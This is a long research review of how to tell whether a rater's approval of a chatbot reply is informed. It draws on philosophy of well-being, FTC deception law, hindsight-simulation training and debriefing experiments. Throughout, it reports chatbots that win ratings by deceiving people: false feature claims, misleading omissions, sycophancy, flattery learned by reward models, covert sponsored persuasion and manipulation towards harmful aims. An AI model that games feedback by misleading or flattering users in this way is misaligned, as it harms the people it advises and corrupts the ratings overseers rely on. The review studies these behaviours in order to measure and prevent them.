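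If a user voices a doubt, a fully sycophantic chatbot reports an alarming headline unless both headlines it has are reassuring. That happens $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Starting from even odds, a user who thinks the chatbot picks at random becomes 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous after one alarming headline. A user who knows how the chatbot picks should reach only 57%. If it gives her a reassuring headline despite her doubt, she can infer that it had nothing alarming to report and should become 69% confident that vaccines are safe, instead of 60%. The way the chatbot picks headlines changes how much evidence each one provides, even though none of them becomes false.

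Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Restricting the chatbot to true headlines reduced the number of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood, but sycophancy still increased that number. Fewer users were misled when they understood the chatbot's strategy and had to infer how often it was used, but the number was still higher than with an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20% of responses were sycophantic. These simulated users reason perfectly, unlike real raters. So in a selection case, telling the rater "this assistant may be sycophantic" probably doesn't count as informing them. It would be better to show them the headline the chatbot left out.

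### Telling the rater everything

If a study could disclose every fact, it would not have to choose between them. Philosophers have examined the idea of full information at length in theories of what is good for a person. The simplest theory of this kind equates a person's good with whatever they want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug and doesn't know its long-term effects. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In both cases it seems natural to ask what the person would want if they knew.

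Henry Sidgwick considered an answer of this kind in 1874, when he linked a person's future good to what they would desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to them. A century later, Richard Brandt built a version of utilitarianism on the desires of a person's fully informed self. But a fully informed self has different needs from the actual person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times, so it has no wish to look them up.

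In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self advises the uninformed one, so it can recommend looking up the times even though it already knows them.

The informed-endorsement test needs the same correction. Viktor rejected accurate criticism of his argument. Once he learns that the argument is circular, the criticism contains nothing new for him, so if we ask whether he finds it useful, he may truthfully answer no. We should instead ask whether it was a good reply to give him before he knew that.

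James Griffin's *Well-Being*, also from 1986, is a standard reference for informed preferences, although Shemmer cites Griffin for the view that it is reasonable to want something only if it is already good. On that view, an informed preference would indicate what is good without making it good. The test classifies approvals and does not define a good response, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

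*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 400 papers and, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 work, lists six goals that developers might give an AI system. One goal, informed preferences, is for the system to do "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". The paper lists a drawback: researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values instead. Disclosing facts to the rater and asking for a second verdict makes part of that correction observable, but the researcher still chooses the facts.

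### Objections to full information

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati argued similarly a year later. One of their arguments is that nobody could hold all the information at once. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it. Some ways of experiencing life exclude others, so the adviser would need to have incompatible points of view at the same time.

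Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness each require being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin adds that Rosati does not show that such an adviser is impossible.

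Sobel considered letting the adviser live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between and all the memories restored at the end. But suddenly recalling a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane.

Rosati also objected that full information could change the person whose preference we wanted. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may have no empathy, but her adviser, the fully informed version of her, needs empathy to understand how her criticism feels to them. She may then not care what the adviser recommends, and may object that the adviser is "not really her". Sobel worried that an adviser used to perfection might even decide that its limited counterpart would be better off dead.

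Most of this does not apply to a test that discloses a few facts. Ruth can learn that her argument is circular without imagining any other life, and she will still be recognisably herself afterwards. Norlin argues more generally that Rosati's arguments count against accounts requiring a person to know everything about their options, but not against every account based on informed desires. Fumagalli (2025) defends a more modest account of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which need complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which need accurate information and considered judgement. He argues that information comes in degrees, and that how much a person needs may reasonably vary with the person and the choice.

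The worry about changing the person does apply when a fact is hard to understand. A rater who needs a year of mathematics to follow a disproof will give the second verdict with different training and perhaps different tastes. Sobel's contemptuous adviser also has a mild equivalent. If the disclosure includes a brilliant reply from another assistant, the rater may mark down a decent reply by comparison, although nothing in the decent reply misled them.

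Sobel's objection about too many voices also applies. A person's informed self today may disagree with their informed self next year, and the theory needs a way to choose between them. Ruth may be furious about the praise tonight and indifferent to it after she graduates. Researchers can deal with this by deciding in advance when to ask, but the date they choose may affect the withdrawal rate.

Disclosing only a few facts also creates a problem that full information would not have. A shopper learns that the recommended camera has no optical zoom and withdraws approval. Then they learn that no camera within their budget has one, and they approve again. For facts $f_1$ and $f_2$,

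$$a(r, I) = 1, \qquad a(r, I + f_1) = 0, \qquad a(r, I + f_1 + f_2) = 1.$$

If a study stopped after $f_1$, this shopper would count as possibly fooled. We can never rule out a further fact that would reverse the verdict, but we can tell the rater the obvious ones. For a recommendation, those include what the alternatives were like.

### Defining relevance without circularity

The most useful objection for the test is that Railton's account may be circular. His adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for the other self. Shemmer points out that we can't simply require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, likewise argues that Railton's account either struggles to give individuals a reason to care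 about what it recommends or is circular.

The test has its own version of this problem if we define a relevant fact as one that would change the rater's verdict. A response then counts as fooling a rater only if they would withdraw approval on learning the facts that would make them withdraw it. Suppose we tell each of 100 raters ten facts and count a fact as relevant only if the rater withdrew approval after hearing it. The withdrawal rate for relevant facts is then 100% by definition. If Ruth still approves, we have to conclude that we haven't found the relevant fact yet, so no result could count as informed approval. And if we look hard enough, we will find some upsetting truth for nearly everyone, as we did for Nadia and her bibliography.

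This is why the definition refers to the standard the rater was judging by. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) borrows David Hume's "sensible knave", who accepts that his attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Tomas could respond the same way if told that his essay is weak.

American consumer law has a similar concept and a practical way to apply it. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A practice is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The agency repeated this standard in a statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, which readers may not recognise as advertising (FTC, 2016).

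Materiality has a lot in common with the informed-endorsement test. According to the FTC, consumers suffer injury if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". Their preferences don't have to be objectively justified, so if Tomas shops for comfort, that preference counts. Deception also covers more than false statements about the product. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis. An objective claim can be deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable grounds for it, because most such claims imply that the advertiser has them. When an assistant that praises every essay says "Your essay is persuasive", the statement seems open to both objections.

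The FTC protects reasonable consumers, while the test is about a particular rater. The FTC quotes an earlier decision that a seller has not deceived the few misguided people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A rater with that belief might well withdraw approval of a bakery recommendation on learning the truth, so a study would need to check what the response said before concluding that it misled the rater.

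The FTC applies the phrase "likely to affect the consumer's choice" by presuming that certain categories of information are material, without waiting to see whether a particular customer changes their mind. The categories help because the phrase alone sounds as circular as "would change the verdict", and the FTC even writes that injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". The presumption covers express claims, matters of health and safety, and a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy and cost, among other categories. A company can offer evidence against it. Outside those categories, the FTC may require evidence that the information is material, such as a reliable consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. Omitting useful information is deceptive only if it leaves consumers with a misleading impression.

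A rating study can do much the same by fixing its list of facts before anyone sees a response. For essay feedback, the list might include whether the argument holds up, whether the teacher would pass the essay, what instructions the assistant had, and how it replies to plainly bad essays. Ruth's second verdict is then informative whether she keeps or withdraws her approval. Giving different facts to different groups of raters would also help show which kind of fact led raters to withdraw their approval. If the researchers are unsure what belongs on the list, they can find out from one set of raters which facts matter and run the test on another, much as the FTC might consult a survey.

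A fixed list will miss facts that matter to only one person. Under the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, which the FTC cites, a fact is material if a reasonable person would regard it as important, or if the speaker knows that this particular listener is likely to. Raters could likewise add facts to the list or remove them before they see the response. If Tomas says in advance that he only wants cheering up, his list would no longer include the circular argument.

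## Asking for a second rating once the outcome is known

A researcher can wait until the rater has acted on a response and then ask for a second rating, instead of choosing facts to disclose. By then, a shopper who approved a camera recommendation knows whether the camera has the feature they needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in both a training method and an experiment. An early version of the paper described it as "simply delaying human feedback", but the delay only helps if raters learn something in the meantime.

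### Forecasts and outcomes

Someone who rates shopping advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. Liang and colleagues use the term "foresight value" for the value the rater expects at this point. The hindsight value depends on outcomes that the advice can't distort.

Let $z$ be the rater's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $s$ be the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average utility the rater will get if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. In simplified notation,

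$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, EU(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \sum_s P(s)\, EU(s,z).$$

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the possible states. The foresight value uses the rater's own beliefs $b$, which the response can change. The expected hindsight value uses probabilities $P$ from a simulator that isn't given the conversation. The rater's state of mind still appears in the second formula because it affects what they buy.

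Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. Buying an 8K television is worth 1, buying one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The listing for the cheapest television does not include its resolution, and the simulator assigns a 30% chance that it has 8K. The chatbot can claim that the television has 8K or admit that the resolution isn't listed.

| Reply | Shopper's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
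|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| The listing doesn't say | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on immediate ratings favours the unfounded claim, while training on hindsight favours the honest reply.

Both values add up rewards over $N$ steps after the conversation, and each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after those steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two policies by at most

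$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards run from −1 to 1, the bound is 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. So a long enough wait makes hindsight ratings nearly as good as ratings from someone who sees the whole future, but a short wait guarantees very little. A television's resolution is obvious on the first evening, whereas bad career advice may take years to show.

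### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for feedback. They call this method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

In the main experiments, the customers were simulated too. The large language model Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy from each, and chose the store with the better service. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each trained on 10,000 such comparisons. The chatbots usually had access to the products' features, which the customer could learn only by asking.

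The researchers also scored each purchase decision directly. This "true utility" is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the item lacks the required feature, and 1 if the item has the feature. If the customer also cares about price, an item with the feature instead scores the price of the cheapest such item divided by the price paid.

In one version of the experiment, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average true utility was −0.71. Hindsight training, which used simulated outcomes, raised true utility to 0.18 and kept satisfaction high. In one test conversation, none of the three televisions had 8K. The model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of them did, while the hindsight-trained model said that none did. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods,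 the immediate-feedback models did worse than the original models and the hindsight-trained models did better, although both had been trained only on shopping.

Most of these results come from partial hindsight, in which the simulated customer learns only a limited amount, such as whether the item they bought meets their requirement. With oracle hindsight, they learn everything, including what the other items were like. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained model recommended one for $950 as the only one that qualified, without mentioning another that also had adjustable racks and cost $770. The customer bought the first, which scores $770/950 \approx 0.81$. Under partial hindsight, this customer learns that the racks adjust but not that the model misled them by omitting the cheaper dishwasher, so they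 have no reason to complain. They might withdraw their approval if they learned about it.

An inaccurate simulator can reward the wrong replies. If the simulator in the earlier example put the chance of 8K at 70% instead of 30%, the unfounded claim would have a hindsight value of 0.4 and would score higher than the honest reply. A chatbot can also earn more reward by steering customers towards whatever products the simulator overrates. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence the simulator's mistakes, because they don't depend on what it tells the customer. The developer can look for these mistakes by comparing simulated purchases with real ones, whereas errors in customers' forecasts change with every new way of persuading them.

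The simulated customer also has to judge the way people do. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios by asking 30 people per scenario which store they preferred. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten majority votes are a small sample, and they don't show how many people disagreed.

In the published version, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and found a similar advantage for hindsight.

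### The experiment with human raters

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

Participants first saw a list of products whose features were hidden, along with a requirement such as "must have 8K resolution". They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, or say they were ready to decide. After at most two questions, they bought a product or left without buying, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. All participants rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Liang and colleagues used the returns to measure regret.

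| Average | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot, because its rivals' customers were slightly happier until they learned what they had bought. Across the ten scenarios, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information 80% of the time, while the hindsight-trained chatbot never did.

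### Why returns are closer to the test than ratings

The informed-endorsement test is about individual raters, so we need to know how many people changed from approval to disapproval. We can't work that out from the fall in the average rating from 3.74 to 2.65. Here is an invented set of ratings from 100 people that matches the published averages and standard deviations (0.94 and 1.55) for the first chatbot.

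| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People giving it first | 27 | 28 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| People giving it second | 8 | 39 | 8 | 0 | 45 |

If a 4 or 5 counts as approval and a 1 or 2 as disapproval, 55 people approve at first. The table doesn't show how the 45 people who end at 1 rated the response at first. They could be exactly those who started at 2 or 3, in which case nobody withdrew approval. Or they could all be among the original 55 approvers, while those who started at 2 or 3 raised their ratings. The withdrawal rate would then be 82%.

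No rater could lower their score by more than four points, so an average fall of 1.09 means that more than a quarter of raters lowered theirs. The standard deviation also grew, so the changes must have varied between raters. But Liang and colleagues compared the first and second ratings as though they came from two separate groups, and did not report how many individuals went from approval to disapproval.

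The choice to keep or return the item does show whether each buyer changed their mind. Buying the television on the chatbot's advice is a form of approval, learning that it lacks 8K is disclosure, and returning it is a withdrawal of that approval. Only buyers could return anything, so a regret of 0.64 presumably means that 64% of buyers returned their purchase. This is the closest figure in the study to a withdrawal rate.

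Even this figure includes some returns that had nothing to do with being misled. If we assume that every suitable purchase scored 1, with no deduction for price, we can use the published averages and standard deviations for true utility to estimate how many people bought an unsuitable item.

| Per 100 participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Bought an item without the feature | 47 | 6 |
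| Bought an item with it | 31 | 49 |
| Bought nothing | 22 | 45 |
| Unsuitable purchases, as a share of buyers | 60% | 11% |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

For the first chatbot, returns are close to what we would expect if people sent back exactly the items that lacked the feature. For the second, the return rate is about twice the rate of unsuitable purchases. At least one buyer in eight seems to have returned an item that met the requirement, perhaps because of its price or because they changed their mind.

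The non-buyers also affect both chatbots' averages. If they left their ratings unchanged, the average among the first chatbot's buyers must have fallen by about 1.4 points rather than 1.1. The hindsight-trained chatbot's steady average is less impressive than it looks, because almost half of its raters received no information between the two ratings. Some of them may have been misled too. A shopper who leaves because the chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K will stay satisfied with the service until someone tells them otherwise.

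A return also reflects the buyer's opinion of the television, whereas the test is about the chatbot's response. A buyer who knew they were taking a chance on an unspecified feature might return the set and still think the advice was fair. Regret can also depend on who gave the advice. In *Guidance Source Matters*, a 2025 experiment on data analysis, participants reported more regret about relying on guidance from an AI (a median of 5) than from an expert or a group of analysts (a median of 2 for each). Distrust of AI can't easily explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.23, because both groups used a chatbot, but it may have raised both figures.

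### What the shopping experiment could not detect

The researchers assigned each participant a requirement, which kept the standard the same for both ratings, as the test requires. But it also meant that nobody in the study could be in Tomas's position. A participant told to find an 8K television has no reason to want the chatbot to pretend that one is available. A real shopper might enjoy hearing that they had chosen well, keep a mediocre television and remain satisfied with the conversation. The experiment shows that people who want a fact will often reverse a decision when they learn that the fact was false, but it can't show what fraction of approvals outside the laboratory depend on wanting facts.

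Participants also could not ask the chatbot where its information came from or point out a contradiction, because Liang and colleagues had generated its replies in advance. With ten scenarios, each chatbot's 100 ratings are reactions to a handful of prepared answers. The average might have been quite different with another ten products, and the reported significance tests do not seem to allow for that. The stakes were also low, since the study took about five minutes and a bad purchase cost the participant nothing.

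Outcomes can mislead raters even in a study without these limits, as the substitute teacher's lucky mark did, and people tend to judge a sensible decision more harshly after it turns out badly. This is less of a worry in the shopping experiment, because the disclosure was about the one feature the participant had to find.

A return also doesn't show why the chatbot was wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, examined that question using the immediate-feedback models from *RLHS*. It took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

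| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. Training weakened the connection between that belief and what the model told customers much more than it damaged the belief itself, so most of the new falsehoods were probably not honest errors. As in the insider-trading experiment, this evidence comes from examining the model, not from customers' regrets.

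The same work also estimated how much utility customers lost through four kinds of language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and true but misleading statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, true but misleading statements were associated with the largest loss, 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unsupported claims. Before training, the loss associated with true but misleading statements was 0.49. A customer misled by a true statement may see that the purchase went badly without realising that the chatbot's selective answer was the reason.

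### Second ratings outside the laboratory

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected second ratings from people who used chatbots for their own purposes. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts a person to rate a conversation about travel, shopping, job applications or one of several other topics. When it later detects a related event, it prompts the person to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. If someone had asked ChatGPT where to go on holiday, the event might be an email confirming a booking.

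These raters bring their own standards, so a user who wanted encouragement can keep approving after the outcome is known. The evidence so far is limited. Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and they gave a second rating to only 71 of their 182 recorded conversations. Trust changed between the two ratings ($p = 0.045$), mostly downwards. Participants rated six qualities, so one result just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They also note that a related event does not prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice. Participants said they had changed their ratings because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options, rather than merely because time had passed. If a larger study confirms this, researchers could ask each person what they had found out and treat the answer as the relevant fact.

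Other studies repeat a question after a delay without recording what people learned. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), participants were more willing to recommend an AI coach than a control activity, by 0.86 standard deviations immediately after using it and by 0.32 two weeks later. Some may have become less willing to recommend the coach because they found its advice poor, and others because they forgot why they had liked it. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who had talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight during the session, and so did 55.7% of those who answered a week later.

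Asking later within the same conversation can make ratings less reliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a chatbot already in public use, reports that people often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattering goodbyes are common. A reward model trained on those clicks learned to favour flattery. The users had rated later but still didn't know whether the advice worked.

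Much more data comes from people who happened to return after acting on a response. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find signs that a conversation had led users to believe something false or act against their own values. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

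The low approval among people who acted is partly a result of the method, because the classifier treated expressions of regret as a sign that they had acted against their values. Each conversation also has only one rating, so we can't tell whether these users would have approved before they sent the message. The high approval among people with false beliefs is more informative. Some of them had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of these beliefs, and most still held them. They had experienced the consequences without learning that the beliefs were false, so a second rating at that point would probably have been another thumbs-up.

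## Asking again after revealing what the system was trying to do

Research ethics usually requires researchers to tell participants what an experiment hid from them before they leave. This debriefing normally comes after the last question so that it can't influence any answers. If the researchers move a question to after the debriefing, or repeat an earlier one there, the debriefing serves as a disclosure, and the informed-endorsement test compares the answers given before and after it.

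Debriefing participants has some advantages over waiting for an outcome. Everyone hears the debriefing, including people who never acted on the advice, and the researchers can be sure it is true because they wrote the system's instructions. But they mostly reveal the system's aim. A participant who learns that a chatbot was trying to get them to choose a certain book still doesn't know whether the book is any good.

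### A book or a dollar

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded titles. Some used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One in five of the books that participants saw was "sponsored", meaning only that the software had picked it at random from the results and promoted it. The five conditions differed in how the software promoted these books.

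| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first on each page | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | Urged participants to choose them, without disclosing the sponsorship | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning | Urged participants to choose them, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each | 55.5% |
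| Chat, subtle persuasion | Urged participants to choose them while hiding the attempt | 40.7% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books first made little difference. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate found with search. The models wrote glowing descriptions of the sponsored books, tied them to the participant's tastes, and gave the other books caveats or a flat line or two, but they rarely made plainly false claims. Their neglect of the other books predicted participants' choices better than their praise of the sponsored ones did. In the persuasion condition without a warning, only 22.3% of participants said they had noticed any bias.

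Each participant then decided whether to keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored, and let everyone make a second, binding decision. The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out their retail price, but nobody knew this when choosing. Keeping the book is a form of approval, so switching to the dollar after the debriefing withdraws that approval.

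Salvi and colleagues predicted that the debriefing would make no difference. We can calculate from their percentages how many people kept the book at first, then divide the number who later switched by that total to get a withdrawal rate.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Then switched to the dollar | Switched from dollar to book | Change in keep rate | Withdrawal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
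| Search | 133 of 402 | 10 | 5 | −1.2 points | 7.5% |
| Chat, placement only | 122 of 403 | 14 | 1 | −3.2 points | 11.5% |
| Chat, persuasion | 152 of 404 | 26 | 5 | −5.2 points | 17.1% |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning | 155 of 400 | 23 | 3 | −5.0 points | 14.8% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 154 of 403 | 24 | 3 | −5.2 points | 15.6% |

A fall of 5 points is a loss of about one keeper in seven, because only a little over a third of participants had kept the book in the first place. In the three persuasion conditions, 73 of the 461 keepers switched to the dollar and 11 other people switched to the book, a net loss of 62 keepers, or 13%. The withdrawal rate leaves out the people who switched to the book, so it is slightly higher, at 16%. More than four in five keepers knew that the chatbot had been promoting certain books and still preferred theirs to a dollar.

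### What the switches can and can't show

The change was statistically significant in the four chat conditions but not in the search condition. Salvi and colleagues conclude that trust built up in conversation may be "uniquely fragile" once people learn of a commercial motive. The keep rate fell by about 4 points more in each persuasion condition than in search, which is unlikely to be chance. But when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, the difference from search was just 2 points, and the published standard errors are too large to rule out no difference. So it isn't clear that talking to a chatbot, as opposed to being persuaded by one, made people more likely to withdraw.

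Even the larger falls under persuasion might only reflect how many people had sponsored books. The persuasion conditions had many more such people, and someone whose book was not sponsored had little reason to give it up after the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues do not report the switches separately for sponsored and other books. Suppose that participants kept both kinds equally often at first, and that everyone who withdrew had a sponsored one. The withdrawal rate among people with sponsored books would then be 28% in the main persuasion condition, 34% with search and 43% with chat placement, so persuasion would not have made them any more likely to withdraw. The real figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table above, and a breakdown of the existing data would settle the question.

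The same assumption about keep rates lets us compare how many people were steered with how many were fooled. The persuasive chatbot led 61.2% of participants to a sponsored book, against 26.8% for the chatbot that only placed such books first. So more than half of the people who chose a sponsored book under persuasion would have chosen something else without it. If these people kept their books as often as everyone else, they made up about 52 of the 152 keepers. Only 26 keepers withdrew, so even if all of them were in this group, at least half of the group kept the choice the chatbot had changed after learning what it had been doing.

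By the informed-endorsement test, sponsorship did not fool these people into keeping the book. The chatbot did persuade them, so this verdict may seem too generous. But a friend who raves about a novel also changes what we read, and we don't usually feel deceived if we still want to read it after learning that the friend was on commission.

### Shoppers who already knew

In one condition, Salvi and colleagues warned participants at the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and they labeled every sponsored book. These participants therefore already knew about the sponsorship when they first decided to keep the book. If the debriefing had only repeated that information, nearly all of them should have made the same decision again. But the keep rate fell by 5.0 points, almost exactly as much as it did among people who had not been warned.

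Many of them may never have taken in the warning. Only 39.9% said they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, even though the labels were visible throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued. If so, the rater's information $I$ didn't include the facts shown on the screen, and the debriefing was the first time these people were properly informed. In that case, a company that labels its chatbot's recommendations couldn't assume that its customers' approval is informed.

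The debriefing also covered more than the labels did. It presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, and Salvi and colleagues think participants found it "meaningfully more informative" for that reason. Someone who knows that a chatbot will promote some books may not realize that it was instructed to push them as hard as it could.

Or the debriefing may have changed participants' mood more than their knowledge. People who hear that they were manipulated may push back, which psychologists call reactance, and a participant could take the dollar to make a point without thinking any less of the book. This would resemble Tomas changing his mind when his teacher stood beside him.

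In the warned condition, 160 people said they had noticed bias and 240 said they had not. Comparing how often each group withdrew could separate some of these explanations. If the withdrawals came mostly from the 240, they had probably not taken in the warning. If both groups withdrew equally often, either the extra information or the reaction to it would be the better explanation.

The similarity between the conditions is weak evidence, because only 23 people switched to the dollar in one condition and 26 in the other. The difference in the change in keep rate could plausibly be almost 4 points in either direction, so the warning might have prevented a good share of the withdrawals or none of them.

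### Advice with a harmful aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) repeated their questions about a chatbot's advice in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, whereas the book experiment repeated a choice. They had 488 people in the United States talk to the chatbot about a topic each person had picked from a short list, such as whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use flattery, fear, appeals to authority and other tactics, but no more than one in each reply.

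For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM revealed the manipulation as it happened. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, participants could open any flagged reply to see the suspect phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the possible hidden aim explained. The interface got this information from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. The other 250 participants used an ordinary chat window.

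The flags greatly reduced how far the chatbot shifted people's beliefs. Participants rated a statement related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, and those with DISARM moved 3.3.

All participants then rated the advice on five 7-point scales. The researchers told them that the chatbot had been instructed to manipulate them, revealed its hidden aim, and asked them to rate the advice again on the same scales.

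| Average rating of the advice | Ordinary chat, before | Ordinary chat, after | DISARM, before | DISARM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Opinions of the advice got worse on every scale in both groups, and all ten changes were statistically significant. As in the television experiment, averages don't give us a withdrawal rate. But Smith and colleagues also report how much the individual changes varied, which puts a floor under the number of people who changed their minds. If ratings fall by $m$ on average and the changes have a standard deviation of $s$, the share of people whose rating fell must be at least

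$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

For accuracy in the ordinary chat group, $m = 0.98$ and $s = 1.31$, so at least 36% of people lowered their rating. For intention to act on the advice, $m = 0.61$ and $s = 1.22$, so at least 20% did. The true shares could be much higher, though some of these people will only have gone from a 7 to a 6.

The five questions are not equally informative. The bias question was whether the advice "pushed me toward one particular conclusion". Someone who has just heard that the chatbot was secretly doing this can hardly deny it, so that rating mostly shows that people understood the debriefing. The accuracy rating is more informative because nobody had told participants that anything the chatbot said was false. They inferred that from the chatbot's aim, which is sensible on average but can easily be wrong about a particular piece of advice.

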